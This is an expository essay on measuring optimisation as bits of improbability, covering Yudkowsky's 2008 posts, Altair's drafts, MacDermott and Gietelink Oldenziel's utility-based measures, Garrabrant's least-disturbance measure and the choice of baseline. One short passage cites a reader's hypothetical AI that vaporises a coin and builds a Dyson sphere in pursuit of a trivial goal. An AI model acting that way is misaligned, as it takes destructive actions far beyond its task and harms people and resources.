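# Optimisation as hitting small targets in large search spaces, when the target is known and when it is not

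## The idea of a small target in a large space

In the theory of intelligence, an optimisation process is anything that steers events into a small part of the range of possible outcomes. A strong chess player steers games towards wins, and natural selection steers populations towards organisms that reproduce well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the idea in a series of blog posts in September and October 2008. He had already used the term in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he considered "Really Powerful Optimization Process" a more accurate name than "superintelligence" for the kind of AI he had in mind.

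Mathematicians and engineers use "optimisation" in a narrower sense. They start with a function, say the cost of a delivery route or the error of a statistical model, and look for the input that makes it smallest. Yudkowsky's observer starts with a result and asks how unlikely a result that good would have been if nothing had steered events towards it. Alex Altair, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, counts a computer that minimises a function as one case of optimisation in the wider sense. Altair (2023) notes in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* that someone who watched the successive values would see them improve in a way that random guesses do not.

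Altair's formal version keeps the 2008 idea almost unchanged. In *Optimization*, Dovetail, a research group that studies the foundations of agency, describes optimisation as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states, but adds that researchers still define the concept differently.

### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) approaches the subject through a puzzle about chess. Yudkowsky, a weak player who plays about two games a year, imagines a game against the former world champion Garry Kasparov. He cannot predict Kasparov's next move. If he could do so every time, he could play those moves himself and would be at least as good as Kasparov. He knows a little about what Kasparov will do, for instance that he will not allow checkmate on the next move if he can avoid it. But he is almost certain that Kasparov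 will win.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) explains what it means to believe that Kasparov is strong by comparing him with an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two men's chess apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player does not change which moves he predicts, but it does lead him to put more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. There are an enormous number of those, and he has no idea which will occur, but the forecast still has content because an enormous number of other positions would refute it. Similarly, when a friend drives a visitor to the airport in a strange city, the visitor cannot guess a single turn but still knows where the car will end up.

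A player who moves at random is also unpredictable, and Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to show how such a player can differ from Kasparov. For every position, he writes down his probability for each move that Kasparov might make, and a computer then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. His forecasts for the computer and Kasparov are therefore identical, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. If the computer plays a move that he thought very unlikely, it has probably blundered. If Kasparov plays one, perhaps a queen sacrifice, Yudkowsky has probably missed the point of it. Kasparov's surprising moves all serve the goal of winning, while the computer's serve no goal, and a list of probabilities for single moves doesn't capture this difference, even if it is well calibrated.

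One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that the path of a ball through a pinball machine is also very hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will finish in the hole, and asked whether this makes gravity a genius. Another reader gave what is probably the best reply. Once an observer knows the probability of each bounce going left or right, they can predict that the ball will reach the hole without considering where it is "trying" to go, whereas the probabilities Yudkowsky assigns to Kasparov's moves do not yield Kasparov's victory. This reply works only for an observer with limited powers, because somebody who knew the true probability of every move Kasparov would make in every position could calculate his victory too. Yudkowsky accepts this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), where he grants that a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain like the moving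 parts of a machine, without mentioning goals. Whether it helps to describe something by its target therefore depends partly on who is making the prediction.

### How rare a good outcome is

To get from the chess puzzle to a number, one has to ask how easily the result could have come about anyway. Yudkowsky gives the example of reordering the letters of a book at random. A trillion attempts would come nowhere near producing a play as good as Shakespeare's. Even the thirteen letters of "To be or not to be" have 10,810,800 distinct arrangements, ignoring spaces. For the letters of the whole of *Hamlet*, the number of arrangements has more than a hundred thousand digits.

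The thirteen letters are enough to introduce the vocabulary.

- The *outcome space* is the set of all end states that the observer counts as possible. For the letters it is the 10,810,800 arrangements.
- An *ordering* ranks the outcomes from worse to better, with ties allowed. A crude one puts Shakespeare's line at the top and leaves everything else level beneath it.
- The *target* is the set of outcomes that count as success. Given an ordering, it consists of every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one that came about, so if Shakespeare's line appears, the target under the crude ordering is that single arrangement.
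- The *baseline* is the probability distribution that would hold over the outcomes if the process in question were absent. If a person draws the letters blindly from a bag, each arrangement is equally likely.
- *Bits of optimisation* express the target's baseline probability as a number of halvings (a logarithm to base 2, with the sign reversed). One chance in two is one bit, one in 1,024 is ten bits, and Shakespeare's line comes to about 23.

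Yudkowsky takes logarithms because the probabilities are too small to compare usefully as fractions. In *Optimization* (2008), he gives the rule of thumb that twenty bits correspond to a target of one in a million.

We count every arrangement ranked "at least as high" as the one that occurred because the probability of a single arrangement is no guide to how good it is. A given string of gibberish is exactly as improbable as Shakespeare's line, since each is one arrangement out of 10,810,800. The line stands out because so few arrangements are as good, and "as good" has no meaning without an ordering. If a reader would have been equally happy with any of a thousand arrangements, the target is about one in 10,800, and the same arrangement scores only about 13 bits.

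Yudkowsky's *Aiming at the Target* (2008) pictures all possible outcomes inside a huge circle, with better outcomes closer to the centre and tied outcomes on the same ring. The closer a result is to the centre, the fewer outcomes are at least as good. Suppose there are five equally likely outcomes, with A worst, B and C tied above it, and D and E tied at the top. Someone who gets B has hit a target that covers four fifths of the space, which is easy to hit, while someone who gets D has hit one that covers two fifths.

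Something can be optimised without being optimal. Yudkowsky's example is the Toyota Corolla, a car of roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Some arrangements of those atoms would make a faster, safer and more economical car, so the Corolla is not optimal. It is still optimised, because nearly all the arrangements are not vehicles, and most of those that are would suit a driver less well. Its designers had to hit a tiny target just to make a car that runs.

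### Why the definition refers to results

Yudkowsky arrived at his idea of optimisation partly by thinking about systems without minds, although his term "preference ordering" sounds like something in a mind. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalls that he had long contrasted human intelligence, which looks ahead, with natural selection, which does not. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a device that constrained which outcomes could happen through a purely physical effect, without thought or evolution. He looked for what the three cases had in common and concluded that each squeezes the future into a narrow region. He came to distrust the word "goal" for this purpose because people who hear it imagine somebody who wants something, and soon argue about whether the goal is wise or whether the system might change it.

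A definition of optimisation in terms of results requires only the outcome, its place in an ordering and the baseline, not the mechanism that produced the outcome. A person on the way to the supermarket fits this definition, because very few sequences of turns lead there. Natural selection also fits, with an ordering that ranks better replicators higher, although no one ever wrote that ordering down or had it in mind. So does a search program such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. An opponent can predict that Deep Blue will win much more easily than they can predict its moves or the final position. After a hard shot on a billiard table, by contrast, predicting where the balls will stop normally requires following the collisions. Altair avoids the word "preference" because it suggests an agent with the ranking in its head, which he regards as a special case.

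The definition is broad enough to include things like stars, a drawback that readers soon noticed. Yudkowsky wrote in *Aiming at the Target* that stars are neither optimisation processes nor the products of strong ones. One reader countered that stars maximise the production of entropy. Another wondered whether star formation was itself a kind of selection among dust clouds, and was told that picking one cloud out of a million amounts to twenty bits at most, very little compared with the cumulative work of natural selection. Asked about solar flares fifteen years later, Altair accepted that the definition includes them, along with balls that roll into basins, and kept the word "agent" for something more demanding. His position fits the definition better, because an ordering and a baseline give an amount of optimisation for anything, including a star. Yudkowsky's remark makes most sense as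 a claim that this amount is small for a star under any ordering worth considering.

The definition also leaves out effort. One reader complained that if only the result counts, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility however long that takes. Yudkowsky deals with effort separately in *Optimization*, where he suggests dividing the bits by the resources the process consumed. He reserves the word "intelligence" for optimisation that is efficient in this sense, so he can call natural selection powerful but, by human standards, stupid. This leaves open how to put time, computation and money on one scale. Readers pressed him on that too, since a foolish person with enough money can also achieve unlikely outcomes.

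### Two inputs and three questions

To apply the definition, an observer must supply an ordering of the outcomes and a measure, which is a rule that gives each set of outcomes a size. If there are finitely many outcomes, the observer can count them. Once the sizes are scaled to add up to one, they can serve as the baseline. Observers can often find a defensible measure because they know something about, for example, how letters fall out of a bag or how atoms arrange themselves when left alone.

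Observers tend not to know the ordering. Kasparov's is public because the rules of chess define a win. But suppose a coin lands thirty times in some random-looking sequence of heads and tails. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that no mind wanted exactly that sequence. There is an ordering that puts that sequence alone at the top, and under it the sequence scores thirty bits, more than Shakespeare's line. Every result scores highly under some ordering, so an observer who can choose the ordering afterwards learns nothing from a high score.

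Yudkowsky answers that an observer who is unsure about a system must use some of the evidence to support the hypothesis that an optimiser is present, some to work out its target and some to estimate its power. The observer should then be able to predict the remaining evidence better than before, and the gain should outweigh the evidence used in those three steps. Otherwise, the observer had no reason to speak of optimisation.

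The budget contains three questions that later work studies with different methods: whether anything is being optimised, how strongly, and towards what. An observer may be able to answer one but not another. In the match between Kasparov and Mr. G, everyone knows that both players are trying to win, and only their strength is in dispute. A spectator who knows that Kasparov is playing, but not which colour he has, knows how strong the optimisation is but not its direction. That spectator cannot say which colour will win, although, as Yudkowsky points out, this is quite different from expecting a draw.

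The hardest case for an observer is a system built by minds about which nothing is known. Yudkowsky imagines a traveller who comes across alien machinery in space and finds in it flexible cables that carry very large currents, at high temperature, without resistance. The traveller has no idea what the electricity is for. Even so, the cables are extremely good at moving power, and from that alone the traveller can infer that a strong optimisation process produced them. The inference depends on ranking cables by how well they carry current, and that ranking comes from the traveller's guess that almost anyone who builds machines, for whatever purpose, will want to move power without wasting it.

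## Counting bits of optimisation when the target is known

Once an observer has an ordering and a baseline, counting the bits of optimisation takes a single formula, which Yudkowsky set out in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If P(x) is the total baseline probability of every outcome that ranks at least as high as x, the rule is

bits(x) = −log<sub>2</sub> P(x).

The rule takes the baseline as given, and choosing one is a separate problem.

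Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and no ties. The best outcome scores 3 bits. For the second best, the target contains the top two outcomes, so P is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The fourth best scores 1 bit, because half of all outcomes are at least that good, and the worst scores 0, because all of them are.

Ties lower the scores. Altair's *Introduction to optimization* takes three fair coins and ranks the eight possible sequences by their number of heads.

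| Heads | Sequences | Share of sequences at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1 | 8/8 | 0 |

With three coins, two heads score only one bit because three of the eight sequences contain exactly two heads, and the sequence with three heads also counts as a success. With any number of coins, all heads scores one bit per coin, while a mixture scores less than one bit per head.

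Altair requires the ordering to cover every pair of outcomes, as better, worse or tied. If an observer could not compare two outcomes, they could not tell whether a process that reached one deserved credit for getting past the other. The calculation uses only the outcomes' probabilities and their places in the ranking. A runner's result therefore gets the same score in seconds, in minutes or as the logarithm of seconds, as long as faster times rank above slower ones.

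The rule also works for continuous outcomes. One reader of Altair's draft asked about events that have probability zero but can still happen, such as drawing one particular number between 0 and 1. Altair replied that the score depends on a range of outcomes, which normally has a positive probability. If higher numbers are better, 0.75 scores 2 bits, since a quarter of the interval is at least as high. Only a result at the exact top of the interval would score infinitely many bits, which Altair finds reasonable because that result would be infinitely surprising.

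Yudkowsky connects the score with entropy, the physical quantity that measures how many microscopic states a system could be in. He imagines a switch that will save or destroy the world, with both settings equally likely. Forcing it to the safe setting is one bit of optimisation. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so whoever forces the switch has to put a bit of entropy somewhere else, such as a photon of waste heat. The photon's state doesn't matter to anyone, so the world has still moved up the ordering. If the ordering gave the exact state of every photon as much weight as the switch, there would be nowhere harmless to put the entropy, and Yudkowsky concludes that optimisation would be impossible.

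### Independent results and repeated runs

Bits add when two systems do not affect each other. If a random outcome would match the result with probability 1/4 in one system and 1/8 in the other, random outcomes would match both results with probability 1/32, so the scores of 2 and 3 bits add up to 5.

The sum is correct only if success means doing at least as well in both systems. If two people each toss three coins and both get two heads, each result scores one bit. The chance of both people doing at least this well is 1/4, which is 2 bits. But if only the total number of heads matters, 22 of the 64 possible sequences contain four or more heads, and the score drops to 1.54 bits. It drops because the total also counts sequences in which one person gets three heads and makes up for the other getting only one.

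Adding bits across runs also makes a machine's total grow each time it repeats the same job. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a puzzle with eight equally likely positions, one of them solved. A machine that always solves it achieves 3 bits of optimisation per run, so its total after two runs is 6 bits, though the machine has not become stronger. The reader proposed using the total to measure the optimisation exerted so far, and the expected number of bits per run to measure the machine's power.

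The two quantities can differ when a machine is unreliable. If it nearly solves the puzzle twice and solves it once, it has exerted 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits, or 2.33 per run. Those three runs might have gone badly, and its long-run average might be much closer to 3. Yudkowsky makes a related point about Deep Blue. Its programmers can regard the program as a job they did once, although the program has to search for good moves again in every game.

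### What luck scores

Pure luck scores above zero on average, because no outcome scores below zero and most score above it. For eight strictly ranked, equally likely outcomes, the scores are 3, 2, 1.42, 1, 0.68, 0.42, 0.19 and 0, and their average is 1.09 bits. As the number of outcomes grows, the average rises towards 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, which is its value for a continuum. Ties lower the average, to 0.82 bits for the three coins.

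Altair puts the "default" amount of optimisation at one bit, since half of all random results fall in the upper half of the ordering. For a continuum, one bit is the median score, and the average is higher because a few rare results score many bits. He is not entirely happy with this, because it seems to him that an average state should score zero and the worst state should score less than zero.

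A score of one or two bits is therefore unremarkable. Under the baseline, the probability of scoring k bits or more is at most one in 2<sup>k</sup>, so Yudkowsky infers that a highly optimised result is strong evidence for an optimisation process. One reader objected that this looks like the familiar misuse of p-values, which give the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one by chance alone. Weighing the evidence requires comparing the probability of the actual result with an optimiser and without one. If any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result counts against the presence of an optimiser, even though a result that good occurs by chance at most once in 1,024 tries.

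The objection is correct. The same reader noted that Yudkowsky's inference is valid if an optimiser is about as likely to achieve one number of bits as any other. The formula gives the probability of doing this well by luck. To judge from that whether an optimiser was at work, an observer also needs some independent idea of what optimisers tend to achieve.

### Small targets and hard problems

A small target is not always hard to hit. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks that each call for a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Many more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but writing a song is much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can do.

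Yudkowsky answered that the task with identical digits looks easy because a person sees the short program immediately. A searcher who could only submit random strings and learn whether each passed would find it harder than the song. Bits measure how hard a target is to hit by blind guessing, but the difficulty for a particular searcher also depends on what the searcher knows and whether near misses give any hint about where to search next.

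The baseline probability of the top rank also limits how high the score can go. One reader described an AI whose only goal is that a coin not come up heads on its next toss. It can score at most slightly less than one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of machinery around a star, to power an endless search for signs that it was tricked. Success at an easy goal therefore can't show how strong an optimiser is. For the same reason, a chess program's win against a beginner is very weak evidence of how well it would do against Kasparov.

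### Progress from a starting point

Yudkowsky's score belongs to a single state. It does not depend on whether the system has just arrived there or has been there all along. Altair calls it "absolute optimization" and adds a relative version for the move from state x to state y:

bits(y) − bits(x) = log<sub>2</sub>(P(x)/P(y)).

With the three coins, going from one head to three gains log<sub>2</sub> 7, or 2.81 bits, and going from three heads to two loses 2 bits. A move between tied states scores zero. The scores for a series of moves add up to the score for the whole change, as long as the observer uses the same baseline throughout. Altair expects the relative version to be more useful, and compares the absolute version to voltage, which is meaningful only as a difference between two points.

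Taking differences removes the positive average that luck produces, but only if the starting point is random. A system that starts at the bottom of eight outcomes and is then shuffled will gain 1.09 bits on average, although nothing has steered it, and one that starts at the top will lose 1.91. Some systems also move up an ordering by themselves, as objects in a crater do if lower ground ranks higher.

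For these cases, *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair's companion piece, defines counterfactual optimisation. The observer picks a set of starting states, runs the system from each for the same length of time, and averages the relative scores. The counterfactual score of a run is its relative score minus that average.

Altair suggests that this lets us talk more precisely about bottle caps, a standard puzzle case because a cap keeps water in a bottle without looking much like an optimiser. Suppose that water inside the bottle ranks above water outside it, and that the baseline probability of its being inside is 1/4. Water in the bottle then scores 2 bits. If a capped bottle starts full and stays full, its relative score is zero. A full bottle without a cap gets knocked over and loses 2 bits. If half the starting states include a cap, the average change is −1 bit, so the capped bottle's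 counterfactual score is +1. Unlike the relative score, this reflects the loss that the cap prevented.

The result depends on the set of starting states. If every bottle in the set has a cap, the average change is zero, and so is the cap's score. One commenter on the draft also doubted that such a comparison identifies what is wrong with calling a bottle cap an optimiser. The commenter thought the problem was that a cap stops keeping the water in once its surroundings change.

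Altair's drafts also reserve the term "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, which is energy per unit of time. Yudkowsky had used the phrase for the total. A plot of the score over time can show patterns that the total does not. For example, somebody who spends savings on training may move down the ordering for years before moving up it quickly. The score at each moment depends only on where the current state ranks, not on its prospects. Altair thinks a dip followed by a steep climb could be a sign of an agent that accepts worse states now to reach better ones later.

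### Whether the size of an improvement should count

All of these scores ignore how much better one outcome is than another. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, ask whether that is a defect. They argue that, intuitively, a process that achieves the second best of three outcomes has done more if that outcome is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. For a theory of optimisation, they have in mind something like Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which made the vague idea of information into a quantity measured in the same unit in every setting.

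They express such differences with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number derived from choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, the average of some utility function with each outcome weighted by its probability. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Multiplying every utility by ten and adding seven leaves the preferences unchanged, so a sensible measure of optimisation should give the same result before and after.

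This requirement rules out the most obvious ideas. For example, suppose we divide the gain in expected utility by the original expected utility. A rise from 10 to 11 is then a gain of 10 per cent, but if we add 90 to every utility, the same rise is a gain of 1 per cent. Altair had run into this problem in his own earlier attempt.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first try measuring each utility from the worst outcome upwards. They replace the share of baseline probability in Yudkowsky's formula with the share of baseline expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Shifting or rescaling the utilities no longer changes the score, but the score now depends too much on the worst outcome, even if that outcome has probability zero. For example, if three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81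 bits. If the observer adds an outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero, the best outcome's score rises to 1.58 bits.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel reject the formula because of this sensitivity. As the imaginary outcome gets worse, the differences between the real ones become negligible and the score approaches Yudkowsky's original count, rather than becoming arbitrarily low as they describe. The formula also fails in the case that motivated it, where there are only three outcomes. The worst contributes nothing to the total, so the second best always scores zero, however good it is.

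### Conditions that leave only expected utility

Later in 2023 the same two researchers stopped testing formulas one at a time and listed what a good measure should do. They scored distributions, because an action usually leads to one of several outcomes with various probabilities. Their measure takes the baseline distribution, the distribution that the action produces and a utility function, and returns a number. They set six formal conditions:

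- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should make only small changes to the score.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number should leave the score as it was.
- So should adding the same number to every utility.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level should score zero.
- Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility should score higher.
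- If someone tosses a coin, fair or biased, to choose between two actions, the score should be the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

They call the last condition convex-linearity. It ensures that every outcome has its own score, as in Yudkowsky's scheme, and that an action's score is the average of the scores of the outcomes it might produce. They also wanted the measure to be "interesting and not weird", meaning that it should reveal something expected utility does not.

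The formal conditions nearly settle the matter by themselves. By convex-linearity, an action's score is an average of scores for outcomes. By the condition on higher expected utility, these averages rank all possible distributions exactly as expected utility ranks them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that the scores for outcomes are the utilities themselves, up to a choice of unit and zero point. The zero point has to make the baseline average zero, which leaves

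score = a × (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the baseline).

The positive factor a sets the unit. It may depend on the baseline and the utilities, for instance by being chosen so that the gap between the best and worst outcomes equals one. The resulting measure no longer involves a small target or a logarithm. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel regard this as moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all six conditions and still be interesting. They don't call it proof, because a factor that depends on the baseline in some subtle way might still be useful.

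The result is not very surprising, because a measure that averages scores over outcomes and always agrees with expected utility is essentially expected utility. A measure that adds anything new must fail one of these conditions, and Yudkowsky's does not always agree with expected utility.

The researchers show this with the same three outcomes, equally likely under the baseline and worth 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the outcome worth 3, and the other gives an even chance of 0 or 4. The guarantee has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but it scores only log<sub>2</sub>(3/2), or 0.58 bits. The gamble scores either 0 bits or log<sub>2</sub> 3, about 1.58 bits, for an average of 0.79.

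Subtracting the average score expected from luck does not help. That average is 0.72 bits here, so the gamble scores above it and the guarantee below it. But the gamble has a lower expected utility than the baseline's 2.33, while the guarantee has a higher one. The scores also jump when outcomes become tied. If the utility of the middle outcome rises from 3 towards 4, the best outcome's score stays at 1.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops to 0.58.

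The gamble wins because averaging the bits treats them as utilities. The three outcomes score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits, so the middle one is about a third of the way up in bits, but it is three quarters of the way up in utility. Yudkowsky's formula does not use the distances between outcomes in utility, so when an observer averages the scores, the baseline determines how far apart the outcomes are.

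### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, proposed a measure that gives up convex-linearity instead. He defines disturbance as how far an action moves the probabilities away from the baseline, whether for better or worse. The amount of optimisation is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high as the action's, so any disturbance beyond that doesn't count.

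To measure disturbance, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, though they note that other choices are possible. For two distributions p and q it is

D(p‖q) = the sum over all outcomes x of p(x) × log<sub>2</sub>(p(x)/q(x)).

The divergence D(p‖q) is the average extra surprise, in bits, of somebody who expects q when the outcomes follow p. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and swapping p and q usually changes its value. In Garrabrant's measure, p is the baseline, and an action's score is the smallest D(p‖q) among all distributions q that do at least as well as the action.

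Take a task with two outcomes, success and failure, each with a baseline probability of 1/2, and an action that raises the chance of success to 3/4. With only two outcomes, no distribution closer to the baseline does as well, so q is the one that the action produces. The score is

½ log<sub>2</sub>(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log<sub>2</sub>(½ ÷ ¼) = −0.29 + 0.50 = 0.21 bits.

If an action makes success certain, the probability of failure is zero, so the last term contains a division by zero and the score is infinite. A success rate of 99.9 per cent scores about 4 bits and one of 99.9999 per cent about 9, and the score grows without limit as the rate approaches 100 per cent. The measure also fails convex-linearity. Someone who leaves the task to chance half the time and guarantees success the other half succeeds three times in four and scores 0.21 bits, whereas the average of the two separate scores, zero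 and infinity, is infinite.

Certain success scores infinity however hard it was to achieve. Guaranteeing that a coin lands heads scores the same as guaranteeing that a lock with a million combinations opens on the first try. Putting the baseline second, as D(q‖p), fixes this. The action with a 3/4 chance of success then scores 0.19 bits, the guaranteed coin scores 1, and the guaranteed lock scores about 20. When success is guaranteed, these scores match Yudkowsky's measure, so an observer who still wants to measure how small the target was should prefer this order.

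Either way round, Garrabrant's measure corrects the three-outcome example. Moving a sixth of the probability from the worst outcome to the best is enough to reach an expected utility of 3, and leaves probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. In the original order, the guarantee of 3 therefore scores only 0.14 bits, although it disturbed the baseline far more than it had to. The gamble lowered expected utility, and for losses MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel subtract the least disturbance that would bring expected utility back to its baseline level. That gives the gamble −0.02 bits, below the guarantee.

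They claim that the measure satisfies every formal condition except convex-linearity. But it no longer gives scores to single outcomes, so an observer who sees one result and doesn't know how often the process would have produced the others can apply Yudkowsky's formula but not Garrabrant's.

### Utility as description length

John Wentworth, another researcher on the foundations of agency, found a different link between utilities and bits. In an efficient code, frequent messages get short codewords and rare ones get long codewords, so that an outcome with probability m takes −log<sub>2</sub> m bits to describe. Wentworth showed that any utility function over finitely many outcomes corresponds to a code of this kind. The observer raises 2 to the power of each utility and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one like probabilities. The codeword for an outcome then has a length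 of

a constant − the outcome's utility.

Outcomes with higher utility have shorter descriptions, so choosing the action with the highest expected utility is the same as choosing the one whose outcome takes the fewest bits to describe on average.

The difference in bits between two options still depends on the scale the observer chooses for the utilities, so this encoding doesn't supply the missing unit. For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the powers of 2 are 1, 8 and 16, which add up to 25, and the codewords take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The guarantee of 3 takes 1.64 bits and the gamble averages 2.64, so the guarantee is better by one bit, which is also the difference between their expected utilities. If the observer doubles the utilities to 0, 6 and 8, the preferences stay the same but the guarantee is better by two bits.

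MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that the translation amounts to adding a constant to the utility function. The extra bits are just the extra units of utility, so whoever chose the size of those units also chose the number of bits. Wentworth's equivalence is still a useful way to think of a utility maximiser, as something that makes the world resemble a particular model. But it can't measure the amount of optimisation on a scale that different observers would share.

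*Measuring Optimization Power* had already briefly suggested a way to use utilities without choosing a unit. An observer who knows the utilities and the likely consequences of each plan can rank the plans by expected utility, then calculate how improbable it would be to pick a plan at least as good as the chosen one at random. Suppose there are four equally likely plans: the gamble and a guarantee of each of the three outcomes. The guarantee of 3 ranks second and scores 1 bit, and the gamble ranks third and scores 0.42 bits. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the scores, because the ranking stays the same. But the observer needs a baseline over plans as well as knowledge of their consequences.

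### Altair's case for an ordering alone

Altair thinks the search for a utility-based measure is misguided. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argues that optimisation means only that a system's state moves up an ordering, while utility functions belong to agents, which have to choose between options with uncertain outcomes. Suppose five states rank from A at the bottom to E at the top, and an agent starts in C. One option offers a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D, and the other offers a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. The ordering alone doesn't determine which option is better. The agent also needs to know how much better E is than D, and how much worse A is than B.

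Altair says natural selection doesn't have to make that kind of comparison, because mutations occur and some of the organisms that carry them die. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, doesn't have to either. It adjusts a model's parameters in whatever direction reduces the model's error.

Another participant doubted that only agents have utilities. If a ball rolling down a hill ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, perhaps those frequencies could serve as something like a utility function for the ball. The participant acknowledged that it would be circular to derive the utilities from what the ball usually does and then use them to measure how well the ball has optimised.

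Altair's position fits the systems he studies. They are deterministic, so each starting state leads to a single sequence of later states, and he has no spread of outcomes to average over. For one known result, the ordering and the baseline are enough to answer Yudkowsky's question of how rarely luck would do as well. The difficulty returns when an observer compares processes whose results vary, as the unreliable puzzle machine's do.

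Even then, an ordering is sometimes enough to choose between two processes. If, for every rank, one process is at least as likely as another to reach that rank or better, its expected utility is at least as high under any utilities that respect the ordering. A machine that always solves the puzzle is at least as good, in this sense, as one that sometimes only nearly solves it. But the guarantee of 3 is more likely to reach the middle rank or better, while the gamble between 0 and 4 is more likely to reach the top, so an observer who has only the ordering cannot choose between them.

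## Choosing the outcome space and the baseline

Yudkowsky's formula takes the outcome space and the baseline as given, so two observers who watch the same process and agree on the ordering can still report different scores. The easiest way to change the score is to list more outcomes. The best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 3 bits. If an observer adds eight worse outcomes and treats all sixteen as equally likely, the same outcome scores 4 bits. If the eight added outcomes are instead better but impossible, it ranks ninth out of sixteen and scores 0.83 bits. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised this kind of case, asking how the calculation changes if a situation makes some desirable outcomes impossible.

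The observer can get the same result without thinking of new possibilities. Suppose the worst of the eight outcomes is that a machine breaks, and the observer distinguishes nine ways it can break. There are then sixteen outcomes, and the best one scores 4 bits.

These changes all come from counting outcomes instead of weighting them by probability. If the machine has a 1/8 chance of breaking, the nine ways of breaking share that 1/8, and the best outcome stays at 3 bits. Impossible outcomes have probability zero and don't affect the score. Worse outcomes that could happen should raise the score, but only by as much as their probability justifies. If their total baseline probability is q, they add −log<sub>2</sub>(1 − q) bits to the score of every better outcome, which is one bit when q is 1/2 and less than 0.02 bits when q is 1/100.

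Some outcome spaces have no natural size limit. Another reader gave the example of searching for a short program that prints the human genome. Whether programs can be up to one gigabyte long or ten hardly affects the search, because any sensible search starts with the short programs. But if every program below the limit is equally likely, the higher limit adds 72 billion bits to the score of the same program. The reader concluded that measures based on the size of the search space are often useless. Someone else in the discussion suggested a Solomonoff prior, a baseline that makes a program roughly half as likely for each extra binary digit in its length. Very long programs then have almost no weight, so the limit barely affects the score. The observer still has to choose the programming language in which to measure length.

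### Uniform over which quantity

If outcomes vary continuously, they can't be counted, so the score depends on the choice of measure. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) asked him how he would choose one. Suppose a machine makes square plates, larger plates are better, and one comes out with a side 0.9 times the maximum. If every side length up to the maximum is equally likely, 10 per cent of plates are at least as good, and the score is 3.32 bits. If every area up to the maximum is equally likely, the share is 19 per cent, because the plate's area is 0.81 times the maximum, and the score is 2.40 bits.

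The two observers of the plates disagree about what the machine would produce if nothing controlled it. Timing a runner in minutes instead of seconds creates no such disagreement, because converting the units also converts the baseline and each time keeps its probability. Side lengths are uniform if a blade stops at a random point along a ruler, whereas areas are uniform if a random amount of metal spreads into a square sheet of fixed thickness. Choosing a uniform baseline therefore makes a claim about the mechanism, and an observer who knows nothing about the mechanism has no good reason to prefer 3.32 bits to 2.40.

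### Removing the process from the baseline

In *Meaning & Agency*, Abram Demski (2023) takes Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport and asks what a baseline without the optimisation process would look like. One possible baseline is that the friend picks a direction at random at every intersection. With ten intersections and three choices at each, there are 59,049 routes. If 30 of them reach the airport in time, arriving in time scores 10.9 bits.

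But the visitor doesn't believe that the friend is turning at random. If we drew possible journeys from the visitor's actual beliefs, nearly all would end at the airport, and arriving would score about zero. To get the 10.9 bits, the visitor has to forget that the friend has a goal and keep every other belief, including those about the streets and the car. Demski thinks it is often clear how to do this, but not in general. He suspects that a procedure for doing it would first have to detect the agent to determine what to forget. In that case, we can use the score to check a guess that something is an agent, but not to find agents in the first place.

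The driver can also be absent in other ways. If nobody is driving, the car never arrives, so arriving scores infinitely many bits. If the friend had never offered a lift, the visitor would have taken a taxi and arrived anyway, so the score is close to zero. The random-turns baseline measures how well the friend steers, while the taxi baseline measures how much difference the friend made to the visitor's day.

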